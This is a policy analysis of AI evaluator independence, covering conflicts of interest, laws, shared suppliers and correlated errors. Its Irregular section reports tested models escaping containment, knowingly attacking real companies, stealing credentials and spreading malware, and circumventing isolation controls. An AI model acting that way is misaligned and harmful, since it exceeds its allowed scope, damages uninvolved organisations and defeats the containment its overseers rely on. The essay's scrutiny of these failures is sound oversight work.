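Anthropic decides which partners move up the tiers. New partners start with less access and less freedom to publish while the company finds out whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

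Some probation is sensible, since a careless evaluator could leak dangerous information about biology. But SecureBio now has to review Anthropic's work while hoping to be promoted by Anthropic, and it needs the company's approval to publish the review. Anthropic could reduce the problem by committing in advance to judge candidates only on their security and competence, and by having someone outside the company decide whether to promote them.

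Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't decline its examiners or choose which agency sends them, whereas Anthropic invited METR and set up the tiers voluntarily.

Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This addresses funding, but Sacks's objection is mainly about social and professional ties, which are harder to measure.

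According to METR's list of updates, it has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research. The promise of no veto will be harder to keep when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic would much rather keep private.

### Accenture's two roles

On 18 September, six days after Amodei pledged to embed evaluators, Anthropic announced Accenture as the first participant. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test models, attack them to find weaknesses, and assess their alignment and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of work.

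Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. The previous December, Anthropic (2025) had announced a multi-year partnership to help businesses move from AI trials to full deployment. The partnership included an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

Accenture sells services built on Claude, the model it is evaluating, so it could lose customers of its own if it found Claude unsafe. This is a more serious conflict of interest than an evaluator's fee, because an evaluator that does nothing else for a developer risks one contract if it reports bad news.

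Anthropic's scheme requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company and to hold no shares in it. Accenture is not financially independent, since Anthropic is paying it directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says that the urgency of the work justifies paying for now and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would remove the fee, but Accenture would still have its Claude business.

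There are also arguments for using Accenture as an evaluator. It knows how large organisations use AI, which few safety non-profits do. It is also a large consulting firm, so it is less likely than a small evaluator to need any one client's money. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also work with other developers, and that Anthropic expects the leading companies to use several evaluators at once.

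An evaluator's size does little to protect its independence. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms of its day, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. What matters is how much the people managing the client relationship stand to lose, which can be a great deal even in an enormous firm. If Anthropic spends its $1 billion evenly, it will spend $200 million a year on evaluation capacity, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August. How much will go to Faculty is unclear, but even a modest share could make Anthropic a very important client.

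Accenture could separate Faculty's evaluators from its sales staff, much as Anthropic has separated the six METR employees from their colleagues. Accenture could also bar anyone responsible for the Claude business from deciding the evaluators' pay and promotion. These measures would help somewhat, although the same shareholders would still profit from both the evaluations and the Claude business.

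### The standards that evaluators and researchers propose

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, relies mainly on disclosure. SecureBio disclosed that it had four days with GPT-6 Astra, which helped readers judge how much weight to give the result but did not get SecureBio more time. The standard is most useful when developers know that unflattering disclosures will become public and offer evaluators better terms to avoid them.

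The Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments, and Charnock and colleagues note that it outlined minimum conditions for making them credible. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR added proposals asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. The letter's minimum conditions were that an evaluator not be owned or governed by developers, have no other significant business with them, and accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

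Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The letter is more lenient on fees, because an evaluator paid a fixed fee whatever it finds would pass. METR's June evaluation would also have met all three conditions, even though OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions. To deserve much confidence, an evaluator would need to satisfy both the letter's conditions, which cover its ties to the developer, and METR's proposals, which cover the terms of the work.

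Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree on access, security, independence and legal protections before an assessment starts. They would give the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether a redaction was material to its conclusions. Disputes over these terms are easier to settle fairly before the assessment, because neither side yet knows what the evaluator will find.

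### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer's employees can tell an evaluator what it is missing, but only if they are not afraid to talk. If they are afraid, even an excellent contract with the developer will not make up for the information the evaluator loses.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated the company's "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information." But two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC.

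Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed his and Korbak's characterisation, saying it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

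The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and both accounts could be true. An employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission may be both helping a safety assessment and breaking company policy. A company also has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, including details that could help an attacker.

Whatever OpenAI's motives, employees who hear two dismissed colleagues blame their dismissals on contact with evaluators are likely to be more careful, particularly if the rules are vague. OpenAI would have done better to set out in writing what staff could tell outside evaluators and to promise not to penalize anyone who stayed within those limits. Anthropic's instruction to treat the METR team like colleagues, with a short list of exceptions, is clearer. Private interviews like those METR proposed would also help, but they protect employees only if the evaluator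 does not have to reveal who told it what.

### What laws and voluntary commitments require

Few of the rules adopted or proposed so far define independence in detail, and none clearly requires two evaluators to examine the same risk.

| Measure | Status | Test of independence | More than one evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Covers developers that sign it | "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | Plural wording, but no duplicate check |
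| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | A state agency assesses expertise, independence and methods | No; developers need not use even one |
| California AB 1405 | Registration by 2029 | AI auditors register with the state | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits from 2028 | An "independent audit" by a third party | No; one third party a year |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Pilot, passed May 2026 | The state selects expert-led organisations | No; up to five in the whole pilot |
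| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | A federal licence | No stated minimum |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | "Independent external", without a definition | No; "an" auditor or evaluator |

The European Union's AI Act only recommends outside evaluation, but developers that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having independent external evaluators test their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that the Code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. A developer could therefore hire an independent evaluator but give it too little access to find anything.

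California's SB 813 lets organisations become independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they show the state's Government Operations Agency that they have the expertise, independence and documented methods to do the work. It doesn't require developers, or the businesses that use their systems, to hire one. AB 1405, a companion bill, requires AI auditors to register with the state, which lets the public see who they are but isn't evidence that they are independent.

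Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside scrutiny. From 2028, large developers will have to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules on catastrophic risk. The audit may involve little new testing of the models. Since the statute refers to "a third party", a developer can use the same firm every year.

Connecticut's pilot gives the state a part in selection by letting it choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. Five organisations could provide duplicate checks if the state assigned two of them to the same system, but they could equally divide the work. The pilot could also go ahead with a single IVO.

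The proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. A separate discussion draft in Congress would give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the government. Ohio's HB 628 would create a voluntary licence and require applicants to show independence from the AI industry as a whole, which is an unusually broad test. Accenture would probably struggle to pass it, and METR might have to explain the free tokens it receives.

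Licensing is a sensible way to exclude organisations with obvious conflicts of interest. However, a licence does not set the terms of each evaluation, which can change from one to the next, as they did for METR at OpenAI. Lawmakers would also need to regulate publication and access, for example by limiting redactions to set categories. Unless a law assigns evaluators to developers, a developer can still pick the licensed organisation it expects to be most lenient.

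The White House Accord is the weakest of these measures, because it has no formal enforcement mechanism and NPR describes the field as lacking uniform rules. Anthropic could cite either METR or Accenture to show it had kept its promise, even though its relationships with the two are very different.

### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

One objection to strict independence rules is that they would exclude most of the people who understand the technology. The field has only a few dozen organisations, and many of the best candidates learned their skills at the companies they would be checking. Someone with no connection to the industry might be independent but miss important problems.

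Several modest rules can together exclude many people. Suppose there are 100 experts in detecting deception by AI models, and four separate rules bar people who have worked for a major developer, its shareholders, its paid consultants and people whose employer sells its products. If each rule excludes 30% of the experts and the exclusions are independent, only 24 remain (0.7⁴ = 0.24). In practice more would probably remain, because former employees are the most likely to hold shares, so several rules would often exclude the same person. The loss would still be serious for a field this small.

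The usual approach is to manage conflicts of interest without banning everyone who has one. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Some of the report's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be subject to these rules, so they have an interest in keeping them workable. Their proposals are nevertheless consistent with practice in other professions.

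Disclosing a conflict of interest does not disqualify an evaluator, but it leaves the conflict in place. Disclosure works best when someone can act on the information, such as a regulator that can reject an evaluator or a second team that can repeat the test. Members of the public who learn that an evaluator owns shares in a developer cannot tell how much to adjust its findings.

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest steps aside from one assessment but can still work on others. It works well for individuals. For instance, a researcher who recently left Anthropic could avoid assessing Anthropic. If she still holds Anthropic shares, she should probably not assess OpenAI either, because she would profit if a competitor looked bad. Recusal helps little when the whole organisation has the conflict, as Accenture does.

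Cooling-off periods reduce an evaluator's incentive to please a developer they hope to work for, which disclosure and recusal do little about. If an evaluator can't join the developer for a year after an assessment, they have less to gain from writing a favourable report. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods for another reason, to protect the developer's secrets, so developers may be more willing to accept them than other restrictions. However, talented people may refuse to become evaluators if it rules out the best-paid jobs in the industry, and a specialist who has to wait two years before auditing a former employer will have outdated knowledge of its systems.

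The objection is also limited to rules about evaluators' ties. Rules about the terms of their work, such as requiring a developer to give up its veto over publication or let evaluators interview staff in private, exclude no experts. These rules burden the developer, mostly by increasing its risk of embarrassment and creating some extra work to protect its secrets. Lawmakers could therefore set strict rules about terms straight away and more flexible rules about ties while the profession is small.

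When an evaluator has a conflict of interest as large as Accenture's, the best compromise may be to use its evaluations but not rely on them alone. Anthropic could have METR, or another evaluator with no stake in sales of Claude, separately examine the most serious risks that Faculty covers. If Faculty found nothing and the other team reported a problem, Accenture would have to explain the difference.

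## Shared owners, funders and suppliers among evaluators

An evaluator can be independent of the developer it assesses and still share an owner, funder or supplier with other evaluators. Suppose two organisations take no money from OpenAI, publish freely and test the same model separately, but rent the same testing platform. A fault in the platform could ruin both tests, and checking the organisations' ties to OpenAI would not reveal this risk.

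In 2026, four rival AI developers with separate safety teams were using the same security company to test their models. The company's misconfigured tests let models from all four reach the open internet, where they broke into the systems of real organisations.

### How evaluators come to share a weakness

Ownership is the most obvious connection. An investor may hold shares in several evaluators, or in both an evaluator and a developer. Sequoia Capital co-led an $80 million funding round for Irregular, the security company at the centre of the 2026 incidents, and also invests in OpenAI, an Irregular client. Another Irregular backer, Assaf Rappaport, runs Wiz, which Google, also a client, agreed to buy in 2025. These ties don't show that anyone influenced a test, but a developer seeking a second opinion on Irregular's work would do better to choose a firm with different backers.

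A dominant funder or client can have the same effect as a shared owner. If several evaluators earn most of their income from one developer, they all have a reason to please it. Pooling money from several developers only partly solves this, because an evaluator paid from the pool still depends on the developers as a group, though not on any single one. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations.

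Evaluators may also use the same tests. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the laboratories that trust its evaluations, and the company says its testing platform serves several leading developers. Sharing tests means that each laboratory doesn't have to build its own, but a mistake in a shared test affects everyone who uses it, and a fault in the platform can affect otherwise unrelated tests.

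Finally, evaluators recruit from a small pool of specialists, many of whom trained at the same few organisations and read the same research. Two teams hired from this pool could work honestly and separately and still miss the same danger. Bak-Coleman has complained that the same names recur on evaluators' boards. This is a different problem, because a board member can also steer an organisation deliberately.

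A remedy for one kind of connection between evaluators can miss others. A public register of shareholders would show that two evaluators have the same owner, but not that they rent the same servers or grade answers with the same software. Weaknesses shared through either kind of connection can remove most of the benefit of a second check.

### Irregular's tests at four developers

Irregular, founded in 2023, tests whether AI models can hack. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* put its staff at about 35 in August 2026, and a co-founder put it at 50 in September.

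The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. As in many capability tests, the models run without their usual safeguards, so the simulation has to be sealed off from the internet. Irregular's simulation was not sealed off, although the models' instructions said it was.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and reached Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began checking its own records for similar escapes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, from three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact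 the three victims. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised that the company was real and carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

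The review missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explained in September that its first search had relied on AI agents and had skipped a set of transcripts. Its staff noticed the gap in August because they were collecting files for METR's investigation, which had not yet begun. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case of similar severity.

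The other developers learned of their incidents from Irregular:

| Developer | What its models reached | When | How it found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Real systems in four incidents (seven runs) | From January 2026 | Its own reviews, in July and August | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | One real website | – | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One outside service | – | Irregular told it | 6 August |
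| Google | Three companies | May 2026 | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

According to OpenAI (2026), its model also attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name, and used credentials it found to operate the site. One of the Google incidents began with the same kind of coincidence. So the developers seem to have shared two faults: the open internet connection and a badly chosen name for the fictional target.

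Google confirmed its incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that Gemini had stopped in all three cases, and that it hadn't needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. This excuse is weak because Gemini stopped only after entering the companies' systems, and the public would have learned from an announcement that the fault affected a fourth developer.

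On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said that it had notified every affected laboratory in late July. Confidentiality agreements may have prevented it from naming Google. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) shows that the public learned about a single fault in instalments as a result of Irregular's silence. A shared supplier may be the only party that knows how far a problem has spread, and each client can decide separately whether to admit its part.

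The cause of the fault is still unclear. Anthropic first blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened at four developers. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that human error and time pressure had caused the fault, and that the company had fixed it within a day. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* noted that he had disclosed few technical details, despite publishing an 11,000-word post in August. The quick repair makes it more troubling that nobody had noticed the fault since January.

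### The Hugging Face breach was a separate failure

Some press accounts treat OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as another of Irregular's failures. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), for example, blames Irregular for it and for the incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

OpenAI's own documents contradict this. OpenAI said in its 4 August statement that the incident at Irregular was separate from the one at Hugging Face. Its technical report places the Hugging Face breach in an internal evaluation environment, where models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. At Irregular, the models didn't have to get around any controls because the internet connection was already open.

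Replacing Irregular, or hiring a competitor to work beside it, would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI ran that test itself.

### The pauses, and what changed afterwards

Irregular paused the OpenAI evaluations and added safeguards to the testing environment. It also cut off internet access for every model it tests and did not plan to restore access until it had a new way to contain them, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular is writing a white paper on how to run such tests safely.

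Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also suspended some of its riskier training environments. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the testing environment. While the tests were stopped, it built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

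By the end of August, the outside evaluations had resumed under new conditions for every organisation that tests an unreleased Claude model with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. By default, tests must run without internet access, and someone must verify this before each one begins. The evaluator should also check that the exercise can be solved, since a model that cannot reach its intended target is more likely to look for other targets. The instructions must state what the model may attack, and a monitor must be able to end the run.

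OpenAI promised to review how it approves risky outside tests and to agree rules with evaluators about isolation, monitoring and when to stop. These measures are sensible, but most of them already made sense in January.

Anthropic also changed its view of how much the environment was to blame. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Closing the connection would have prevented the harm without changing the models' tendency to take such actions.

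Irregular lost little business over the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they were still working with it. In Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, co-founder Omer Nevo said that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but no client has contradicted him. The developers may have been satisfied with the repairs. They may also have had few other suppliers to choose from, which would have limited how much pressure they could put on Irregular.

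### Would a second contractor have helped?

Using different contractors would have limited the damage from one company's mistake. The table shows what happens if four developers need tests, each contractor independently has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of a serious containment fault, and a fault reaches all of that contractor's clients.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one fault | Chance that it reaches all four developers | Average number of developers reached |
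|---|---|---|---|
| One contractor tests all four | 10% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Two contractors test two developers each | 19% | 1% | 0.4 |
| Two contractors each test all four | 19% | 19% | 0.76 |

Splitting the developers between two contractors makes it much less likely that all four have the problem at once, but it doesn't reduce the average number affected. If every developer hires both contractors for a duplicate check, the risk of a model escaping nearly doubles, because a fault at either contractor is enough to let it out. The duplicate check does make it less likely that a danger goes unnoticed, because both contractors would have to miss it.

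A different evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute, had its own problems the same summer. It deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them clearly what else they could do with it. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's model. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that the other developer's model had left exposed. Testing rival models in the same place can create risks that neither developer's own tests would reveal.

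The institute did, however, notice its incident much faster than Irregular. Its evaluation began on 25 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular's earliest known incident, from January, went undetected for about seven months. This comparison favours the institute's monitoring, but the two cases differ too much to support a general ranking.

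A second contractor might have exposed Irregular's fault sooner if it had run the same exercises in an isolated environment. A model that could not reach its target there would have got stuck, whereas Irregular's runs at Anthropic involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models went far outside the exercise. That difference would have been a good reason to investigate, but only if someone had compared the two sets of transcripts. A contractor that ran completely different exercises would not have provided this evidence.

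Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact, which would probably have missed the six runs it identified in July. Those six were about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. If staff had read a random 1% of the transcripts and recognised every incident they saw, they would have had a 6% chance of finding at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶). Reading 10% would have raised the chance to 47%.

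Anthropic acknowledges that validating the internet connections before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the fault sooner. Either check would have been cheaper than hiring a second contractor. Four developers and Irregular each had reason to check, but the fault persisted, possibly because each assumed that someone else had done so. In a letter that September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

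A second organisation may be most useful in a dangerous test if it inspects the first one's containment and reads its transcripts, which adds a check without creating another place from which a model can escape. Repeating the full test still makes sense when missing a danger would be worse than a breach, provided someone also inspects the second organisation's test environment.

### METR's work for several developers

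Irregular supplied a particular kind of test, and METR is becoming a similar supplier of independent judgement. During 2026 METR assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, investigated the Hugging Face breach and agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents at Irregular. It then placed six employees, more than a tenth of its full-time staff, inside Anthropic and took on a study of OpenAI's largest training run.

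This concentration has advantages. METR's Frontier Risk Report could draw conclusions about the industry because one organisation had inside access to four companies. An evaluator that knows how Anthropic monitors its agents can recognise a gap in OpenAI's monitoring that a newcomer would miss. Splitting the work among four organisations with strict confidentiality agreements would lose much of this knowledge.

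The disadvantage is that every developer relying on METR's methods could repeat any mistake in them, such as underestimating how well models can work without human help. When METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how it counted cheating, which shows how much one methodological choice can matter. A second group that measured the model in its own way would add more reassurance than one that read METR's report and agreed with it.

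METR also holds information from several rival developers, which makes it attractive to thieves and means that one successful attack might expose several of them at once. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and that in May attackers had probed its public systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security afterwards. It deserves credit for reporting near-misses that it could have kept quiet.

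One way to limit that damage is to give each evaluator less access and data. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends granting outsiders only the access and data they need, and for a limited time. Anthropic's separation of the METR team from the rest of METR follows the same logic. But stricter separation makes it harder for METR to compare developers, and that comparison is the best argument for using METR at all of them.

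A further difficulty is that evaluators increasingly have to judge one another, as in METR's investigation of the Irregular incidents. METR found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own tests. Its agreement with Anthropic has good terms, including access for an initial eight weeks to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. However, METR may work alongside Irregular again, and may someday need Irregular to review one of METR's mistakes. This is hard to avoid in such a small field. Security specialists from outside AI would help with questions about networks and logs, where knowledge of language models matters less.

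### A few philanthropic funders

METR depends on donors because it refuses payment from AI companies. Bak-Coleman pointed out that many of the same donors also fund other safety non-profits. A donor can create a weakness shared by the whole field by paying generously for research on one danger and little for research on another, even if it never interferes with a finding.

Evaluators that share a donor can also lose their funding at the same time. Suppose three evaluators each spend $10 million a year and each receive $6 million of it from the same foundation. If the foundation changes its priorities and withdraws, they lose $18 million of their combined $30 million. If each had a different foundation, losing one would cost $6 million and leave the other two evaluators' funding intact. An evaluator is of little use as a backup if it runs out of money at the same time as the organisation it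 is supposed to replace.

Unlike a developer, a philanthropic foundation worried about catastrophic risk has no commercial reason to want a favourable report, and may even prefer an alarming one. Critics who think METR is too gloomy about AI and critics who think it is too close to Anthropic both point to the same social circle, but the first group fears that METR will overstate the risks and the second that it will understate them. A safety non-profit and a commercial evaluator with unrelated backers would make a better pair than two non-profits with the same main donor. Public money would help too, although governments also change their priorities.

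### When a developer buys into an evaluator

A takeover can immediately end an evaluator's independence. Goodfire studies OpenAI's models during training, and Mowshowitz noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying it. A purchase would turn Goodfire into an in-house team. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025, so OpenAI is sharing information about unreleased models with a company in which its main rival has a stake, though the stake appears too small to give Anthropic any control.

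Meta's investment in Scale AI shows how quickly a company's other clients may react when one client buys a stake in it. Scale mainly supplied developers with human-labelled training data, but it also ran evaluations, and in February 2025 the US government's AI safety institute chose it as its first approved outside evaluator. That June, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but said it had started doing so before the deal.

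Google's main concern was confidentiality. A supplier of training data learns what its customers are trying to improve, and Google didn't want Meta to find out. An evaluator learns what a model does badly and which safeguards fail, which is even more sensitive. So if a developer bought a widely used evaluator, the developer's rivals would probably stop using it, even if its findings remained unbiased. They would then all need a replacement at the same time, and few are available.

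Meta caused this with a 49% stake, which a rule covering only full takeovers would have missed. Even a smaller stake can come with a board seat or access to information. A contract could instead require an evaluator to tell its clients before any developer buys a significant stake, let them retrieve their data and end the agreement, and keep working during a handover. These terms would not prevent a purchase, but they would give the other developers time to respond.

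### The European rules for credit-rating agencies

European Union regulation of credit-rating agencies offers a legal model for keeping evaluators separate from one another. A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the leading agencies gave excellent ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. The EU responded with Regulation 1060/2009, which it strengthened in 2013 with Regulation 462/2013.

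**Limits on holdings in rival agencies.** Anyone who holds at least 5% of one agency may not hold 5% or more of another, sit on its board, or have the power to appoint its board members. The shareholding limit doesn't apply to diversified funds that don't have significant influence over the agency.

The ban on serving on two boards would apply to AI evaluators almost unchanged, and would address one of Bak-Coleman's complaints. The limit on shareholdings would work for companies such as Irregular but would not affect METR, because a non-profit has no shares. Lawmakers would need an equivalent for donors, such as a cap on the share of income that two supposedly separate evaluators may receive from the same source. While donors are scarce, a strict cap could bankrupt evaluators, so requiring them to publish the share of income they receive from each major donor would be a safer start.

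There is little direct evidence that the limit made ratings more accurate. The exception is also broad. Large index-fund managers, including Vanguard, have held more than 5% of each of the parent companies of Moody's and S&P, the two largest agencies.

A company that wants a credit rating for a structured finance product, such as a bundle of loans sold to investors in slices, must hire at least two agencies to rate it independently. The agencies may not belong to the same group, hold voting rights in each other or share a board member.

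This is the regulation's most useful idea for AI, because it requires a duplicate check and defines what makes the two checkers separate. None of the AI laws and proposals so far clearly does either. A similar rule could require two evaluators for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, and only one for lesser risks. It would need an extra condition about suppliers, because two evaluators that both used Irregular's platform would pass all the European tests, and one misconfiguration could still ruin both evaluations.

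The rule's own effect is hard to isolate. The European Central Bank had already begun to require two ratings for bundles of loans that banks offered it as collateral, so many issuers would have hired two agencies anyway. A second rating also doesn't show that the second agency disagreed when it should have.

Under a rotation rule, a rating agency may rate new re-securitisations (bundles made from pieces of other bundles) from the same source for no more than four years. It must then wait as long as the contract lasted, up to four years, before rating that source's new re-securitisations again. The rule exempts agencies with fewer than 50 employees working on ratings, or with less than €10 million in annual revenue from ratings. It also does not apply if at least four agencies each rate more than 10% of these products.

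Rotation would make it harder for a developer and an evaluator to grow too comfortable with each other, and would force each developer to have another evaluator ready. But an evaluator often needs months to understand a developer's systems, and a developer forced to replace METR today might have to use a much less capable evaluator. METR would be small enough to qualify for the European exemption, so it could stay. A better version for AI would rotate the individuals who lead an assessment, or bring in a new evaluator for one risk at a time while the old one remained.

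The European experiment provides almost no evidence about whether rotation works, because few companies were still issuing re-securitisations after the crisis and the EU banned most of them from 2019. The European Commission decided in its 2016 review not to extend rotation to other kinds of rating.

A borrower that hires two or more credit rating agencies must consider using at least one with no more than 10% of the market. If it doesn't hire one, it must record that fact. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises the agencies, publishes a list of them with their market shares to help borrowers find smaller ones.

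A developer could have a similar duty to consider an evaluator that doesn't already work for its main rivals. This would take little effort and might have led one of Irregular's four clients to try someone else, but on its own it would probably change little. Years after the European rule took effect, the three largest rating agencies still had over 90% of the market. Investors know and trust them, so a borrower gains little by choosing a lesser-known agency, and it can satisfy a duty to "consider" one without doing so seriously. More competition could even do harm if the newcomers won business by being lenient.

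New AI evaluators also can't demonstrate their skill without access to the models. A duty to consider them would work better if developers also had to give promising newcomers a small paid assignment, such as repeating an established evaluator's test. The newcomer would gain experience, and the developer would learn whether the original result could be reproduced.

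## How correlated errors weaken a second check

Two evaluators can have different owners, funders and suppliers and still miss the same danger, because some dangers are hard for anyone to find. The earlier figure of 1% for joint misses rests on the assumption that the two evaluators miss problems independently. Software engineers made the same assumption from the late 1970s, when they had separate teams write versions of the same critical program to improve reliability. Experiments later showed that the versions often failed together, and the mathematics that explains why also applies to evaluators.

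### The chance that both evaluators miss

Suppose each evaluator has a probability p of missing a hazard. The correlation between their misses, r, is 0 if they miss independently and 1 if they always miss the same hazards. The chance that both miss a hazard is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

Suppose two evaluators each miss a hazard with probability p, and their misses have correlation r. Let A equal 1 if the first evaluator misses the hazard and 0 if it finds it, and define B the same way for the second. A × B equals 1 only if both miss, so the chance of a joint miss is the average of A × B. That average is the product of the averages of A and B, which is p², plus their covariance, a measure of how much they vary together. The covariance is r times the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)), so the chance of a joint miss is p² + r·p(1 − p).

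The table shows the results for evaluators that each miss 10% of hazards.

| Correlation (r) | Both miss | Second evaluator misses a hazard that the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Even a modest correlation between two evaluators' errors removes much of the benefit of a second check. When each of four risks is checked by a second evaluator, the chance of missing at least one problem falls from 34% to 4% if the evaluators' errors are independent, but only to 14% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3.

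Correlation matters more when the evaluators are better. If each misses 1% of hazards and their errors are independent, both miss one in 10,000, but a correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 31 in 10,000. At that correlation, the second evaluator misses at least 30% of the hazards the first one missed, however good the two are.

Correlation has one small advantage, because evaluators block fewer safe models when their false alarms overlap. If two evaluators each raise a false alarm on 5% of safe models, and either alarm is enough to stop a release, they block 9.75% of safe models when their false alarms are independent and 8.3% when the correlation is 0.3.

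### Failures with a shared cause

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with back-up equipment. A plant may have three emergency pumps, but if a technician makes the same maintenance error on all three, none of them will work. Engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share β of each pump's failures come from causes that disable every pump at once, and that the rest are independent. If each pump fails with probability p, the chance that all n pumps fail is approximately:

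βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

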